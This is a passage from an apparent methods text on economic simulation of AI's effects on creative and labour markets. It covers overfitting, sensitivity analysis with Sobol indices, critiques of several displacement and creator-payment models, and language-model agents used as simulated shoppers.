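Adding parameters makes it easier to match the data but can make predictions worse, a problem called *overfitting*. A modeller with five adjustable parameters can often match five moments exactly, whether or not the model resembles the market. Some of the parameters will then be reproducing chance events in the data, such as one unusually good Christmas. *The Perils of Tweaking*, a paper on setting parameters from aggregate data, points out that a parameter meant to describe individual behaviour can also lose that meaning once the modeller adjusts it to improve the overall fit. For example, an illustrator's "patience" might end up compensating for a mistake in the ranking rule.

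One defence against accepting a wrong model is to fit more moments than there are parameters, because the model may then be unable to match them all. Another is to leave some statistics out of the fitting and check afterwards whether the model reproduces them.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Testing, not presuming, adequacy*, used both with the records of a Japanese retailer of second-hand luxury goods. They divided about 42,000 buyers into four groups by whether they bought in shops or online and whether they lived in Japan. For each group, they simulated buyers choosing brands and trained a neural network to estimate the model's five parameters from 14 statistics. The network recovered most of the parameters well on artificial data.

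The model did not fit the real data. For each group, Shao and colleagues measured how far the real statistics were from those of a typical simulated market, and compared this distance with a limit that 95% of simulated markets stayed within. The distances for the real markets were 1.6 to 1.8 times the limit. The most consistent error was in how expensive the purchased brands were. Adding a parameter that shifted buyers towards more expensive or cheaper brands reduced the distances to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the limit, which was still too far.

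Shao and colleagues then checked two statistics they had not used to fit or repair the model. One showed that the model also failed to reproduce how much buyers differ in the number of brands they buy. They conclude that a model like this one, in which buyers choose independently of one another, can't reproduce all the main features of the market at once. A neural network trained on the wrong model will still produce an estimate for every parameter, and the estimates themselves may not reveal the problem.

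### Behaviour that changes when policy changes

Even a correct model of past behaviour can fail when people respond to a new policy, as American policy-makers found in the 1970s. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas.

Predictions about a change in the platform's rules can also fail because sellers respond to the change. Suppose an experiment has shown that human works really are better, so the predicted human share under equal exposure is 71%, assuming there are still 300 AI works. If the platform had been limiting the exposure of any seller who uploaded too many works, equal exposure would remove AI sellers' reason to hold back. If they then uploaded 900 works, the human share would fall to 739/(739 + 900), or 45%, with no change in buyers' tastes or the quality of the works.

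A modeller can allow for this by giving AI sellers a rule for deciding how many works to upload, based on what they expect to earn. She can estimate that rule only if their expected earnings have varied in the past. If the platform has never changed its exposure policy, its sales records may contain nothing to estimate the rule from.

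## How much do results move when one model's assumptions change?

When a modeller can't estimate a parameter from the data, she can still try a range of plausible values to see how much the results change. If they barely change, the missing measurement matters little.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) separates two tasks that modellers often confuse. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the results vary when all the uncertain inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to that variation, so the modeller knows which to measure next. Economists often say "sensitivity analysis" when they mean uncertainty analysis.

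### One assumption at a time

The simplest test is to change each input in turn while keeping the others at their starting values. Suppose AI causes human creators to lose a share of their sales equal to $a \times b$, where $a$ is the share of buyers who see AI work and $b$ is the share of those buyers who switch to it. Nobody has measured either share, so each could be anything from 0 to 1.

A modeller who starts with both $a$ and $b$ at 0.5 gets a loss of 25%. Changing either one alone moves the loss between 0 and 50%, so she never sees the 100% loss that occurs when both are 1. If she had started with $b$ at zero, changing $a$ would have had no effect, and she might have concluded that it doesn't matter how many buyers see AI work.

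Changing one input at a time misses more of the possible settings as the number of inputs grows. If each input's range is scaled to the same length, the possible settings form a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a higher-dimensional cube for more. Tests that start at the centre and change one input at a time stay inside the largest ball that fits in that cube. With three inputs, the ball fills about half the cube. With ten, according to Saltelli and colleagues, it fills 0.25%, and nearly all the rest is in the corners, where several inputs are extreme together.

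Testing sensitivity by changing one input at a time is still very common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that about a third relied on this method for their sensitivity analysis. Of the 18 papers in economics and finance, eight used it and five varied inputs together. One-at-a-time tests are adequate if a model is linear, but only about 7% of the models were clearly linear.

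Varying one input at a time needs few runs. If the modeller tries many values of an input, she can see how the result changes across them, including any point where it changes suddenly. The method is a good way to start, but it can't show how inputs interact.

### Latin hypercube sampling

Trying every combination is rarely possible. Five values for each of ten parameters give nearly ten million settings. *Latin hypercube sampling* covers the ranges with far fewer. The modeller divides each parameter's range into $N$ equal intervals and draws $N$ settings so that every interval of every parameter appears exactly once. With $N = 5$, a sample for the lost-sales example might look like this, using the middle of each interval for simplicity:

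| Setting | $a$ | $b$ | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% |

When a simulation involves chance, Hamis and colleagues run each setting many times and take the median result. They then plot these medians against each parameter and calculate the correlations. With enough settings, the correlation between $a$ and lost sales would be about 0.65.

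There is no firm rule for choosing $N$. Hamis and colleagues report a suggestion that four-thirds of the number of parameters is usually satisfactory, or about 13 settings for ten parameters, but they use 100. The larger number seems much safer, because one rule of thumb they list accepts a linear relationship only if the correlation is at least $2/\sqrt{N}$. This threshold is 0.55 with 13 settings and 0.20 with 100, so the smaller sample would miss all but the strongest effects.

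Correlations can also miss effects that aren't linear. If more AI content first raised welfare and then lowered it by the same amount, the correlation could be close to zero even though AI content had a large effect, which the scatterplot would show as a curve.

### Sobol indices

*Sobol indices* divide the variance of the result among the parameters, including the part that comes from parameters acting together. They don't require a linear relationship between the parameters and the result, but the usual versions assume that the parameters vary independently.

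Chance has to come out first. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does this by running the simulation $K$ times at each setting $x$ and using the average, $\hat Q(x)$, as an estimate of the expected result, $Q(x)$. The *first-order index* of parameter $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)},$$

and its *total index* is

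$$S_{T_i} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid x_{\sim i}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)},$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the parameters except $i$. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned the value of $x_i$. The total index is the share that would remain if she learned everything else.

In the lost-sales example, $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average of the square of each is 1/3, so the variance of the lost sales is

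$$\mathrm{Var}(ab) = \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{7}{144}.$$

If the modeller knows $a$, her best estimate of the loss is $a/2$, because $b$ averages 0.5. The variance of $a/2$ is $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{12}$, or 3/144. The first-order index of $a$ is therefore 3/7, and by symmetry so is that of $b$. The total index of $a$ is 1 minus the first-order index of $b$, or 4/7. The difference between the two indices of $a$, 1/7, is the *interaction*, the share of the variance that arises because each parameter's effect depends on the other's value.

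The total index is the right one for deciding which parameters to ignore, because a parameter with a small first-order index can still matter a lot in combination with others. The modeller can fix a parameter anywhere in its range with little effect on the result if its total index is near zero.

Such an analysis takes many runs. An efficient sampling scheme needs $N(Q+2)$ settings, where $Q$ is the number of parameters and $N$ is a sample size the modeller chooses. In *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, Rohr and Nardini (2025) set $N$ to 512 and used 6,144 settings for the ten parameters of a simulated tumour. A market modeller who wanted 30 pairs of runs at each of that many settings, one with AI and one without, would need 368,640 runs.

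Sobol indices also depend on the range given to each parameter, so a modeller can make almost any parameter look unimportant by giving it a narrow range. If a survey narrowed $b$ to between 0.4 and 0.6, the first-order index of $a$ would rise from 43% to 95%, although nothing about buyers or AI had changed.

The indices also don't show where a market switches from one kind of behaviour to another, a limitation that Garrone (2025) points out in *Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models*. A parameter might have a high index because it changes incomes steadily, or because every human creator leaves once it exceeds some value. Rohr and Nardini deal with this by sorting simulated tumours into groups that look alike and then checking which parameter values produced each group. Simulated markets could be sorted in the same way, into those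 that collapse, recover or never change.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a Sobol analysis as part of its response to the criticism that models of whole economies have too many parameters. The analysis is a partial response at best, because it can show that only a few parameters matter but provides no evidence about their values.

### Changing the rules

Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models* that modellers should vary the agents' rules as well as the model's parameters. They treat each rule as an additional input, with its different versions as the possible values, and run every combination.

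One study used a classic simulation of an organisation in which people, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move around and meet by chance. The researchers varied three rules and seven parameters, which gave 11,664 settings, and ran each setting 100 times. They measured the share of decisions that solved a problem, which averaged about 10%. Of these ten inputs, the one that mattered most was the rule for whether a problem could come up at any opportunity or only at opportunities no more important than itself. It still mattered most when they widened the parameters' ranges, and they would have missed its effect if they had varied only the parameters.

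Some parameters exist only under certain rules. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a farm simulation in which the dose of a second round of fertiliser has no meaning if the farmer fertilises only once. Standard methods fill in a default dose, which distorts the sensitivity indices. The paper develops a method that records which parameters are active and corrects for how often they are active. The same difficulty arises in a model of AI and jobs.

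### A labour market with AI applicants

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The model treats hiring an AI worker and buying AI software as the same event, in which a firm fills a position at a certain cost per period. Fofanah says the parameters are stylised and the results "put no numbers on real markets". The paper is useful here because it varies many of its assumptions and reports how the results change.

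The model has 300 people and 25 firms, and each firm starts with eight positions. AI workers arrive in period 40. In each period, some workers leave their jobs, firms add or cut positions, people and AI workers apply, and firms hire and may then replace people with AI.

People find openings through a *matching function*, a standard device in labour economics for the time and luck involved in finding a job. With $U$ people looking and $V$ openings, the number of meetings is

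$$M = 0.6\,U^{0.5}V^{0.5}.$$

If 100 people are looking for work and there are 25 openings, 30 meetings occur, and each produces one application. AI workers skip this step, and each one without a position applies to five firms per period. The supply of AI applicants is effectively unlimited. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they choose a person over an AI worker if both cost the same.

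A firm adds a position if it expects the position to earn enough to cover the cost of the worker and of advertising. The revenue from a firm's $n$th position is

$$MR(n) = 1.2\left(\frac{8}{n}\right)^{1/\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Wages never change. Finally, a firm dismisses a person if an adequate AI worker is available and would save more over 12 periods than the cost of firing, which is normally 2.

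Fofanah ran each setting with and without AI, using 30 seeds. The headline setting has an elasticity of 2 and AI workers that cost 70% of the human wage. The table shows how much AI raises unemployment at that setting and under other assumptions.

| Setting | Rise in unemployment (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 4.1 | 3.5 to 4.6 |
| Elasticity of 1.5 | 7.2 | 6.3 to 8.0 |
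| Elasticity of 4 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| Elasticity of 8 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| AI costs 80% of the wage | 7.0 | 6.2 to 7.7 |
| AI costs 90% of the wage | 7.5 | 6.9 to 8.0 |
| AI costs the same as a person | 9.2 | 8.6 to 9.9 |
| Matching half as efficient | 3.4 | 2.8 to 3.9 |
| Matching twice as efficient | 4.8 | 4.2 to 5.4 |
| Weight on job seekers in matching, 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| Weight on job seekers in matching, 0.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.4 |
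| Firms cannot add positions | 23.7 | 23.2 to 24.2 |

### Why the numbers move

At the headline setting, AI reduces the number of people with jobs by 12.2. When Fofanah raised the firing cost to 8, which stopped dismissals, AI reduced it by 5.0, entirely through its effect on hiring. Allowing dismissals therefore accounts for the other 7.2. An average run had 21.5 people dismissed, but only about four of them were out of work at the end. The rest of the loss falls on other job seekers, because dismissed workers compete with them for the openings that AI doesn't fill.

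The gap in unemployment also depends on when one measures it. It is 8.3 points when AI arrives and 9.1 in the next period. It shrinks to 2.9 by the middle of the run, as dismissed workers find jobs and firms grow, and ends at 4.5.

Demand elasticity affects the results because it determines how quickly extra positions lose their value. If the human wage is 1, a firm's 13th position earns 0.87 at an elasticity of 1.5, 0.94 at 2 and 1.13 at 8. At the two lower elasticities, the position is worth filling with AI, which costs 0.70, but not with a person. At 8, it is worth filling with either. When demand is this elastic, firms grow enough to employ the AI workers and nearly all the people who would have had jobs without AI. With AI, firms have 367 positions in total at an elasticity of 8, compared with 291 at 1.5.

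Unemployment rises more than twice as much when AI costs the same as a person as it does at the headline setting, where AI costs 70% of the wage. Dismissals stop because replacing people saves nothing, but firms also have less reason to grow, so they have 277 positions instead of 312. AI still fills many openings because people often don't reach them. In this model, a tax that raised AI's cost to the full wage would therefore put more people out of work.

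That result may depend on an odd feature of the rules. A firm can open its 13th position because it expects to hire cheap AI, then fill it with a person who happens to apply first. The person costs 1, but the position earns only 0.94. The paper mentions no rule against hiring at a loss, so cheap AI may protect people's jobs partly by leading firms to make unprofitable hires.

If firms can't add positions, each AI hire takes a position that a person could have had, and unemployment rises by 23.7 points. Elasticity then has no effect, because it appears only in the rule for adding positions. Pianet and colleagues describe this problem. A standard analysis that mixed runs with fixed and adjustable positions would make elasticity look less important than it is when firms can grow.

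### Does the matching process cause the losses?

Fofanah concludes that displacement follows from the structure of search and matching "at every price we tested". That is true, but it covers only four prices, from 70% to 100% of the human wage, all at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 8, only one price was tested, and the interval for displacement includes zero.

The range of prices is also narrow for creative work, where generating raw text can cost less than 1% of a writer's fee. The rise in unemployment gets smaller as AI gets cheaper, but this may not continue below a third of the wage, where even a firing cost of 8 would no longer prevent dismissals. The rise is largest at the highest price tested. If firms hire only when it pays, the effect must eventually fall to zero as AI gets more expensive, but the paper doesn't show where it starts to fall.

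Matching alone doesn't normally produce these job losses. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023) examines whether migrants raise unemployment among people already looking for work. In the standard matching model they don't, because firms create jobs in step with the number of workers. The paper gets unemployment only by adding *job rationing*, which combines a falling return to each extra worker with a wage that doesn't adjust. Fofanah's model has both. AI workers differ from migrants because they cost less and skip the search, but Fofanah's results fit this explanation well. When elasticity is high, the return to extra workers hardly falls, and the job losses almost disappear.

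The matching tests support the same conclusion. Doubling the efficiency of people's job search raises AI's effect from 4.1 points to 4.8. If people lost jobs mainly because they search slowly, the change should have reduced the effect by helping them compete with AI. Fofanah writes that the matching function "does not drive the result", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main conclusion. The paper doesn't include a direct test, such as making AI applicants use the matching function too.

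**Unlimited AI applicants.** Fofanah cut the number of applications per AI worker from five to one and found little change when AI costs as much as a person, with a rise of 8.5 points instead of 9.2. But the supply of AI workers was still unlimited, so one application each was enough to fill every opening. Limiting the number of AI workers would be a more important test. The unlimited supply also explains why mistakenly rejecting up to 15% of adequate AI applicants made no visible difference, since another was always available. This assumption is reasonable for software that anyone can copy, but less so if computing power is scarce, because AI's price would then rise with demand instead of staying fixed as it does in the model.

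Wages are fixed in the model, so people can't accept lower pay to keep or win a job, and firms can't respond to cheaper labour by adding positions. Flexible wages would probably reduce the rise in unemployment, but some of the harm would then appear as lower pay, which the paper doesn't measure.

Without AI, the headline market has 250 positions for 300 people, so at least 50 people, or about 17%, must be out of work. The paper doesn't state the actual unemployment rate without AI, but the rate after AI arrives is a little over 32%, which is 4.1 points higher. That puts the rate without AI at about 28%, far above normal in a rich country. About 216 people are working, and about 34 positions are empty because the firms and the job seekers haven't found each other.

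These empty positions help explain the size of the effect. After AI arrives, about 107 AI workers have positions. Roughly 62 of these are new, 32 would have been empty without AI, and 12 or 13 would have gone to people, so about one AI worker in nine displaces a person. If people searched more efficiently, they would fill more of the empty positions before AI arrived and have more to lose afterward, which is probably why better matching makes the effect larger.

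The same calculation shows an inconsistency when AI costs as much as a person. If AI holds 38% of the 277 positions, at most about 172 people can be working, but the reported loss of 27.7 jobs implies about 188. The paper may measure these quantities over different periods, in which case job losses could still be growing when the run ends.

Fofanah never varies the number of people or firms, so the tests don't show whether a market with more jobs would suffer more or less. The answer isn't obvious, because dismissed workers would find new jobs sooner, but more people would have jobs to lose.

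### How to report sensitivity

At Fofanah's headline setting, the 95% interval is about one point wide, while changing elasticity moves the estimate by seven points. A report should therefore give the full range of results, the range tested for each input, and the reason for choosing that range. Over the values tested, elasticity moves the effect more than AI's price does, but that ranking might change if the tests included prices as low as 5% of a wage.

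Readers also need to know whether an effect ever changes direction. In the organisation that Borgonovo and colleagues simulated, more opportunities to decide raised, on average, the share of decisions that solved a problem, but lowered it in 26.5% of the comparisons. These decreases all occurred under one of the two versions of the rule about problems. An average would have hidden them, so Borgonovo and colleagues draw a separate line for every comparison and test whether each change is larger than chance would produce.

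In Fofanah's model, AI doesn't clearly reduce unemployment in any reported setting, but the effect of other assumptions can depend on AI's price. When AI is cheap, letting each AI worker make ten applications instead of one reduces the rise in unemployment from 5.8 points to 4.3, because firms fill new positions with AI before they start replacing people. When AI costs as much as a person, the same change makes the rise slightly larger, 9.2 points instead of 8.5, though that difference could be due to chance.

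A report should name the assumption that affects results most and list the important ones left untested. Here, the most influential assumption tested is whether firms can add positions. The untested ones include fixed wages, the endless supply of AI applicants and the shortage of jobs. If firms can add positions, the best next step is to measure how much more customers buy when AI makes a product cheaper, because that response could reduce the estimate from seven points to almost zero.

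## Why do models of the same market reach opposite conclusions?

Within Fofanah's model, the rise in unemployment ranges from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. Models by different researchers can disagree even about the direction of an effect, because they differ in several structural assumptions at once. For example, one 2026 paper finds that paying creators leads people to make more work by hand, while another finds that it lets AI take more of their sales.

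### A bonus for high-earning work

In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, works differ in style rather than quality. A creator can make a work in her preferred style by hand, at a cost, or get one from AI for free. The AI works have random styles, with some appearing too often and others too rarely. The platform can't tell which works are AI-made, so it pays a fixed bonus for any work whose revenue reaches a threshold.

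This favours handmade work because neglected styles earn the most. If a share $p$ of consumers want a style and a share $q$ of works have it, each such work earns its creator

$$(1-\gamma)\sqrt{p/q},$$

where $\gamma$ is the platform's share of revenue. If the platform keeps 90%, a work earns 0.10 when supply matches demand and 0.20 when the style has four times as many consumers per work. An AI user reaches a neglected style only by luck, but a creator who prefers that style can reach it every time.

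The simulation has 26,500 consumers, of whom 40% have tastes clustered around −2 and 60% around 2, on a scale from −4 to 4. Creators' tastes are spread in the same way. A handmade work costs 0.10, so creators would just break even without AI. In the one-period runs, the AI is a small generative model trained on only 2,650 works. In the ten-period runs, a better-trained AI learns each period from the previous period's works.

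| Platform's policy | Revenue per consumer, one period | Profit per consumer, one period | Total profit, ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.781 | 0.781 | 7.602 |
| 0.15 for works earning at least 0.110 | 0.862 | 0.806 | 8.163 |
| 0.15 for works earning at least 0.105 | 0.877 | 0.789 | 8.191 |
| 0.20 for works earning at least 0.101 | not reported | not reported | 7.759 |

Practically all the works appear to be AI-made unless the platform offers a bonus, which leads many creators, especially those with unusual tastes, to go back to working by hand. The gap between revenue and profit implies that the platform pays the bonus on about 37% of works at the 0.110 threshold and 59% at 0.105. Some of the works that receive it are AI-made but happen to be in a neglected style.

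Without a bonus, the AI's output drifts over ten periods towards 0, which is midway between the two groups of consumers and matches almost no one's taste. The 0.105 threshold costs too much to be the best choice for a single period. Over ten periods it is the best choice because it also protects the AI's training data, but it raises total profit by only about 8%.

The case for a bonus also depends on the AI producing too little of some kinds of work that consumers want. In a simpler example, half of consumers want one kind of work and half want another. If only 10% of the AI's works are of the second kind, the platform does best with a bonus of about 0.09. If 20% are, it does best with no bonus, and every creator uses AI.

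### A payment for training data

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* has two creators at opposite ends of a range of tastes. Consumers value a creator's work less the further their own taste is from hers. An AI trained on both creators' work can match any taste exactly. Events happen in this order:

1. The platform decides whether to offer AI and whether to pay for training data.
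2. It sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI work.
3. The creators decide whether to stay and, if there is a payment, whether to let the AI train on their work. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her.
4. Consumers buy.

The table applies the paper's formulas to its main example. The creators' works have qualities of 0.7 and 0.4, and creators receive 30% of their own sales. If the platform pays for training data, they also split 30% of AI revenue equally.

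| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.275 | 0.351 | 0.625 |
| Price of AI work | none | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Better creator's share of consumers | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Weaker creator's share | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| AI's share | none | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Better creator's income after costs | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Weaker creator's income after costs | 0.005 | 0 | 0.071 |
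| Platform's profit | 0.106 | 0.429 | 0.389 |

The result comes from the platform's choice of price in step 2. Without payment, sales are the weaker creator's only income. If she left, the AI would lose her training data and the platform would lose its profitable AI business. The platform therefore keeps the price of creators' work at 0.351, which brings her just enough buyers to cover her costs.

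If the creator is paid a share of AI revenue, that share is about 15 times her costs, so she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work to 0.625 and steer buyers towards AI. Even a consumer whose taste matched hers exactly would value her work at only 0.4, which is below the price, so nobody buys it. The AI's quality and price are the same in both cases.

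The platform earns less when it pays, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. Consumers lose too, because fewer of them can buy a creator's work for less than it is worth to them.

The displacement also depends on AI being easy to use. In this example, the weaker creator would start selling again only if consumers' prompting effort exceeded about 0.36, roughly two-thirds of the AI work's quality of 0.55.

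### The payments reward different things

A creator earns the bonus by making a work that consumers respond to, but she earns the training payment by letting the AI learn from her work, whether or not anyone buys it. That would explain why the bonus encourages new work and the training payment doesn't protect sales.

The models also leave out different responses, so neither could have produced the other's main result. In the training-data model, creators can't change the quality of their work or how much they make, so payment can't lead them to produce more or better work. In the bonus model, consumers pay no prices, so the platform can't raise prices to push them towards AI.

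A model by Keinan and Ben-Porat falls partway between them, because creators choose both how much to invest in quality and whether to share their work with the AI. *Revenue-Sharing as Infrastructure* (2026) describes the model's main result, that giving creators part of the AI revenue can lead all of them to share their work voluntarily.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as harm. "Displacement" in the training-data paper means lost sales, but both creators earn far more with payment than without it. Readers could use the same table to argue for the payment if they want creators to have an income, or against it if they want people to keep buying human work.

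The models also differ on whether AI is good for the platform. In the bonus model, the platform would earn 0.90 per consumer without AI, in theory, and earns 0.781 in the simulation with AI and no bonus. In the training-data example, AI without payment quadruples the platform's profit. The results differ mainly because AI produces random styles in the bonus model and matches every taste perfectly in the training-data example. Real systems are somewhere in between, since users can steer them but not perfectly.

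### Why human creators survive in some models

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, ask whether AI will drive human creators out. In the version where AI is an outside rival, its output depends on how much work humans make:

$$\text{AI output} = \alpha s^{b},$$

where $s$ is total human output, $\alpha$ measures how efficiently the AI uses it, and $b$ is between 0 and 1. Human and AI works share users' attention in proportion to their output.

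The formula largely ensures coexistence. At the paper's default settings, $\alpha$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.6, so 100 units of human work lead to 16 units of AI work, which receive 14% of the attention. With 10,000 units of human work, the AI's share falls to 2.5%. The output of an AI that can produce unlimited copies and variations from what it has learned would not follow this formula.

Yao and colleagues call the outcome a symbiosis because, in a large market, AI can reduce human output only by a limited factor. At the default settings, their bounds still allow human output to fall by up to about 63%.

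In the other version, any creator can switch to AI at no cost. Those who find it most expensive to work by hand tend to switch, and almost everyone does if the number of creators grows much faster than the audience. As AI improves, total human output falls, but the average output and earnings of the remaining human creators rise. Much of that rise may come from lower earners leaving the group being averaged. If three creators earn 1, 2 and 9, the average is 4. If the first two switch to AI and the third's earnings fall to 8, the average doubles even though she earns less. Yao and colleagues also attribute the rise to reduced competition, which would actually benefit those who remain.

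Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, study a platform that must obtain a fixed amount of content in each field, such as sports or music. It buys some content from human creators, and AI uses that work to produce more at no cost, in the same field or others. They prove that the platform always buys some human work in every field. It may buy more than it needs in a cheap field because the extra work helps the AI produce content for expensive ones.

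This survival result also depends heavily on the formulas. If AI output is the square root of human output, 0.0001 units of human work produce 0.01 units of AI work, a hundred times as much, so the first small amount of human work is always worth buying. But the amount that survives can be very small, and in one of the paper's examples human output in a field is close to zero.

### What a 46.5% gain means

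Ai and colleagues report that AI raises the platform's revenue by 46.5% and social welfare by 21.0%, averaged over ten simulated markets. Both baselines are negative, because revenue is defined here as minus the platform's payments to creators, and welfare as minus the creators' costs.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to creators | 30.90 | 16.52 | −46.5% |
| Creators' costs | 5.66 | 4.47 | −21.0% |
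| What creators keep | 25.24 | 12.05 | −52% |

The 46.5% gain in revenue is therefore a 46.5% cut in what the platform pays creators. The last row, which is not in the paper, subtracts costs from payments and shows creators losing about half their profit.

The percentages also leave out what the content is worth. If it were worth 100 to the platform, AI would raise profit from 69.1 to 83.5, or by 21%. If it were worth 40, profit would rise from 9.1 to 23.5, or by 158%. The saving is 14.4 in both cases, which makes it the more useful number to report.

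The welfare gain may also be due to chance. With only ten markets, an approximate 95% interval for the saving in creators' costs runs from −0.5 to 2.8.

### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* | *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* | Yao and colleagues | Ai and colleagues | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
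| Who uses AI? | Any creator | The platform and its customers | An outside rival, or any creator | The platform | Creators switch to AI if they can; otherwise they lose business to it |
| Does total demand grow? | Consumers are fixed, but they like more works when supply fits their tastes | Yes, people who bought nothing buy AI work | Only if human output grows | No | With fixed demand, AI mostly replaces human work |
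| Does AI depend on new human work? | Only over ten periods | Yes, a creator who leaves takes her data | Yes | Yes | Losing human creators makes AI worse, which limits how far it replaces them |
| How does the platform rank works? | It shows works close to each consumer's taste | No ranking | Attention follows output | No ranking | Early luck can't make one creator a star |
| Who sets prices? | Nobody; creators get a fixed share of revenue | The platform sets consumers' prices | Nobody | The platform sets creators' pay | Payment can raise consumers' prices only in the training-data model |
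| Main conclusion | A bonus brings back handmade work | Payment raises creators' incomes but cuts their sales | Humans and AI coexist | Every field keeps some human work | |

Ranking works by popularity made attention extremely unequal in the simulation by Morini and colleagues. None of the four models does this, so all four may understate how unequal creators' incomes would be. The two Zhang models also differ in that AI output clutters the market and makes buying less pleasant.

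### Putting one question to several models

Researchers can find out which assumption causes a disagreement by putting the same policy into each model, measuring the same outcomes and changing one assumption at a time. If the policy is a payment to creators, they might measure the number of new human works, human creators' share of sales and their income. If a result disappears when one assumption changes, it may be an artefact of that assumption.

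The single price in the training-data model is a good candidate for such a test. If the platform could price each creator's work separately, nothing would change with payment. Without payment, the platform would raise the better creator's price to about 0.65 and leave her with 4.6% of consumers, just enough to cover her costs. Payment would then increase her share to 7.5%, while the weaker creator would still lose all her sales. AI's share would rise by only 2 percentage points, compared with 32 under a single price, so most of the displacement in this example comes from the pricing rule.

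Another test would be to let the AI keep what it had learned from a creator after she left. The paper acknowledges that the platform would then have less reason to protect her sales even without payment.

Simulations with the same average inputs are not necessarily comparable. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms each choose one of two AI models to offer. The AI models' average scores among users are 0.625 and 0.825 in both cases compared. If the lower-scoring model is the best one for half the users, the platforms choose different models, but if it is the best for nobody, both choose the higher-scoring one. Two simulations of a creative market could disagree for the same reason, even if their AI had the same average quality.

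Yao and colleagues and Ai and colleagues both conclude that human creators survive, but their agreement is weak evidence that this will happen, because both assume that AI output depends on new human work. Ai and colleagues cite Yao and colleagues for a similar assumption, and the two papers share an author, Haifeng Xu. If AI can keep producing from old data, both conclusions lose much of their support.

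Both models also leave out fixed costs such as rent, so a creator can usually produce a tiny amount at almost no cost. At the default settings, some creator would still find it worthwhile to produce a little even if AI output were fixed in the outside-rival version. A better test would add a minimum income below which creators leave.

Handmade work does not survive in every one of these models. It can disappear in the one-period bonus model, which doesn't assume that AI needs new human work. In that model, every creator uses AI if the AI covers the market well enough and the platform pays no bonus.

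The idea that human creators will move into niches is somewhat better supported, because two models reach it through different mechanisms, which is more informative than agreement between models that share a formula. In the bonus model, creators move into niches because AI rarely produces certain styles. Yao and colleagues find a similar move in a simulation with five topics of different popularity, and they attribute it to tougher competition from AI in the popular ones.

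But part of the second result may be an artefact of the units in which the model measures work. Yao and colleagues make AI stronger by raising the exponent $b$, which increases its output only where human output is above 1. With 0.5 units of human work, raising $b$ from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts AI output from 0.66 to 0.54, so a "stronger" AI produces less in a small enough niche. When they cut creators' costs to a tenth, people made more work, and average earnings in niche topics fell rather than rose as AI improved, as would be expected if the units accounted for part of the original gain.

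## Can language models stand in for human creators and consumers?

In most of the models so far, researchers wrote the agents' decision rules themselves, and many of the disagreements come from those rules. With a *language-model agent*, the program instead describes a situation in words, asks a large language model what a particular person would do, and carries out the answer. Such an agent can respond to things that are hard to put in an equation, like a picture's style or a label saying that AI made it. It is difficult to find out whether real buyers would respond the same way.

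### From persona to purchase

In the stock-illustration market, one buyer's decision might take five steps:

1. *Persona.* The program looks up a description of the buyer, such as a designer at a small travel magazine who buys four pictures a month.
2. *Memory.* It adds her past purchases, or a summary of them.
3. *Observation.* It adds the works at the top of the platform's list, with their prices and labels.
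4. *Prompted choice.* It sends all this to the language model and asks which picture she buys, if any.
5. *Parsed action.* It extracts the choice from the reply, checks that she can afford it and records the sale.

*LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to play customers of the clothing chain H&M. One persona is a customer aged 25 to 34 who mostly buys trousers and usually pays between $18.98 and $22.93. The model receives a photograph and description of a pair of jeans and returns the probability that this customer would buy them at each price on a list. The printed reply includes the plausible explanation that discounts make a purchase much more likely because the customer usually pays $19 to $23, but that price range came from the persona.

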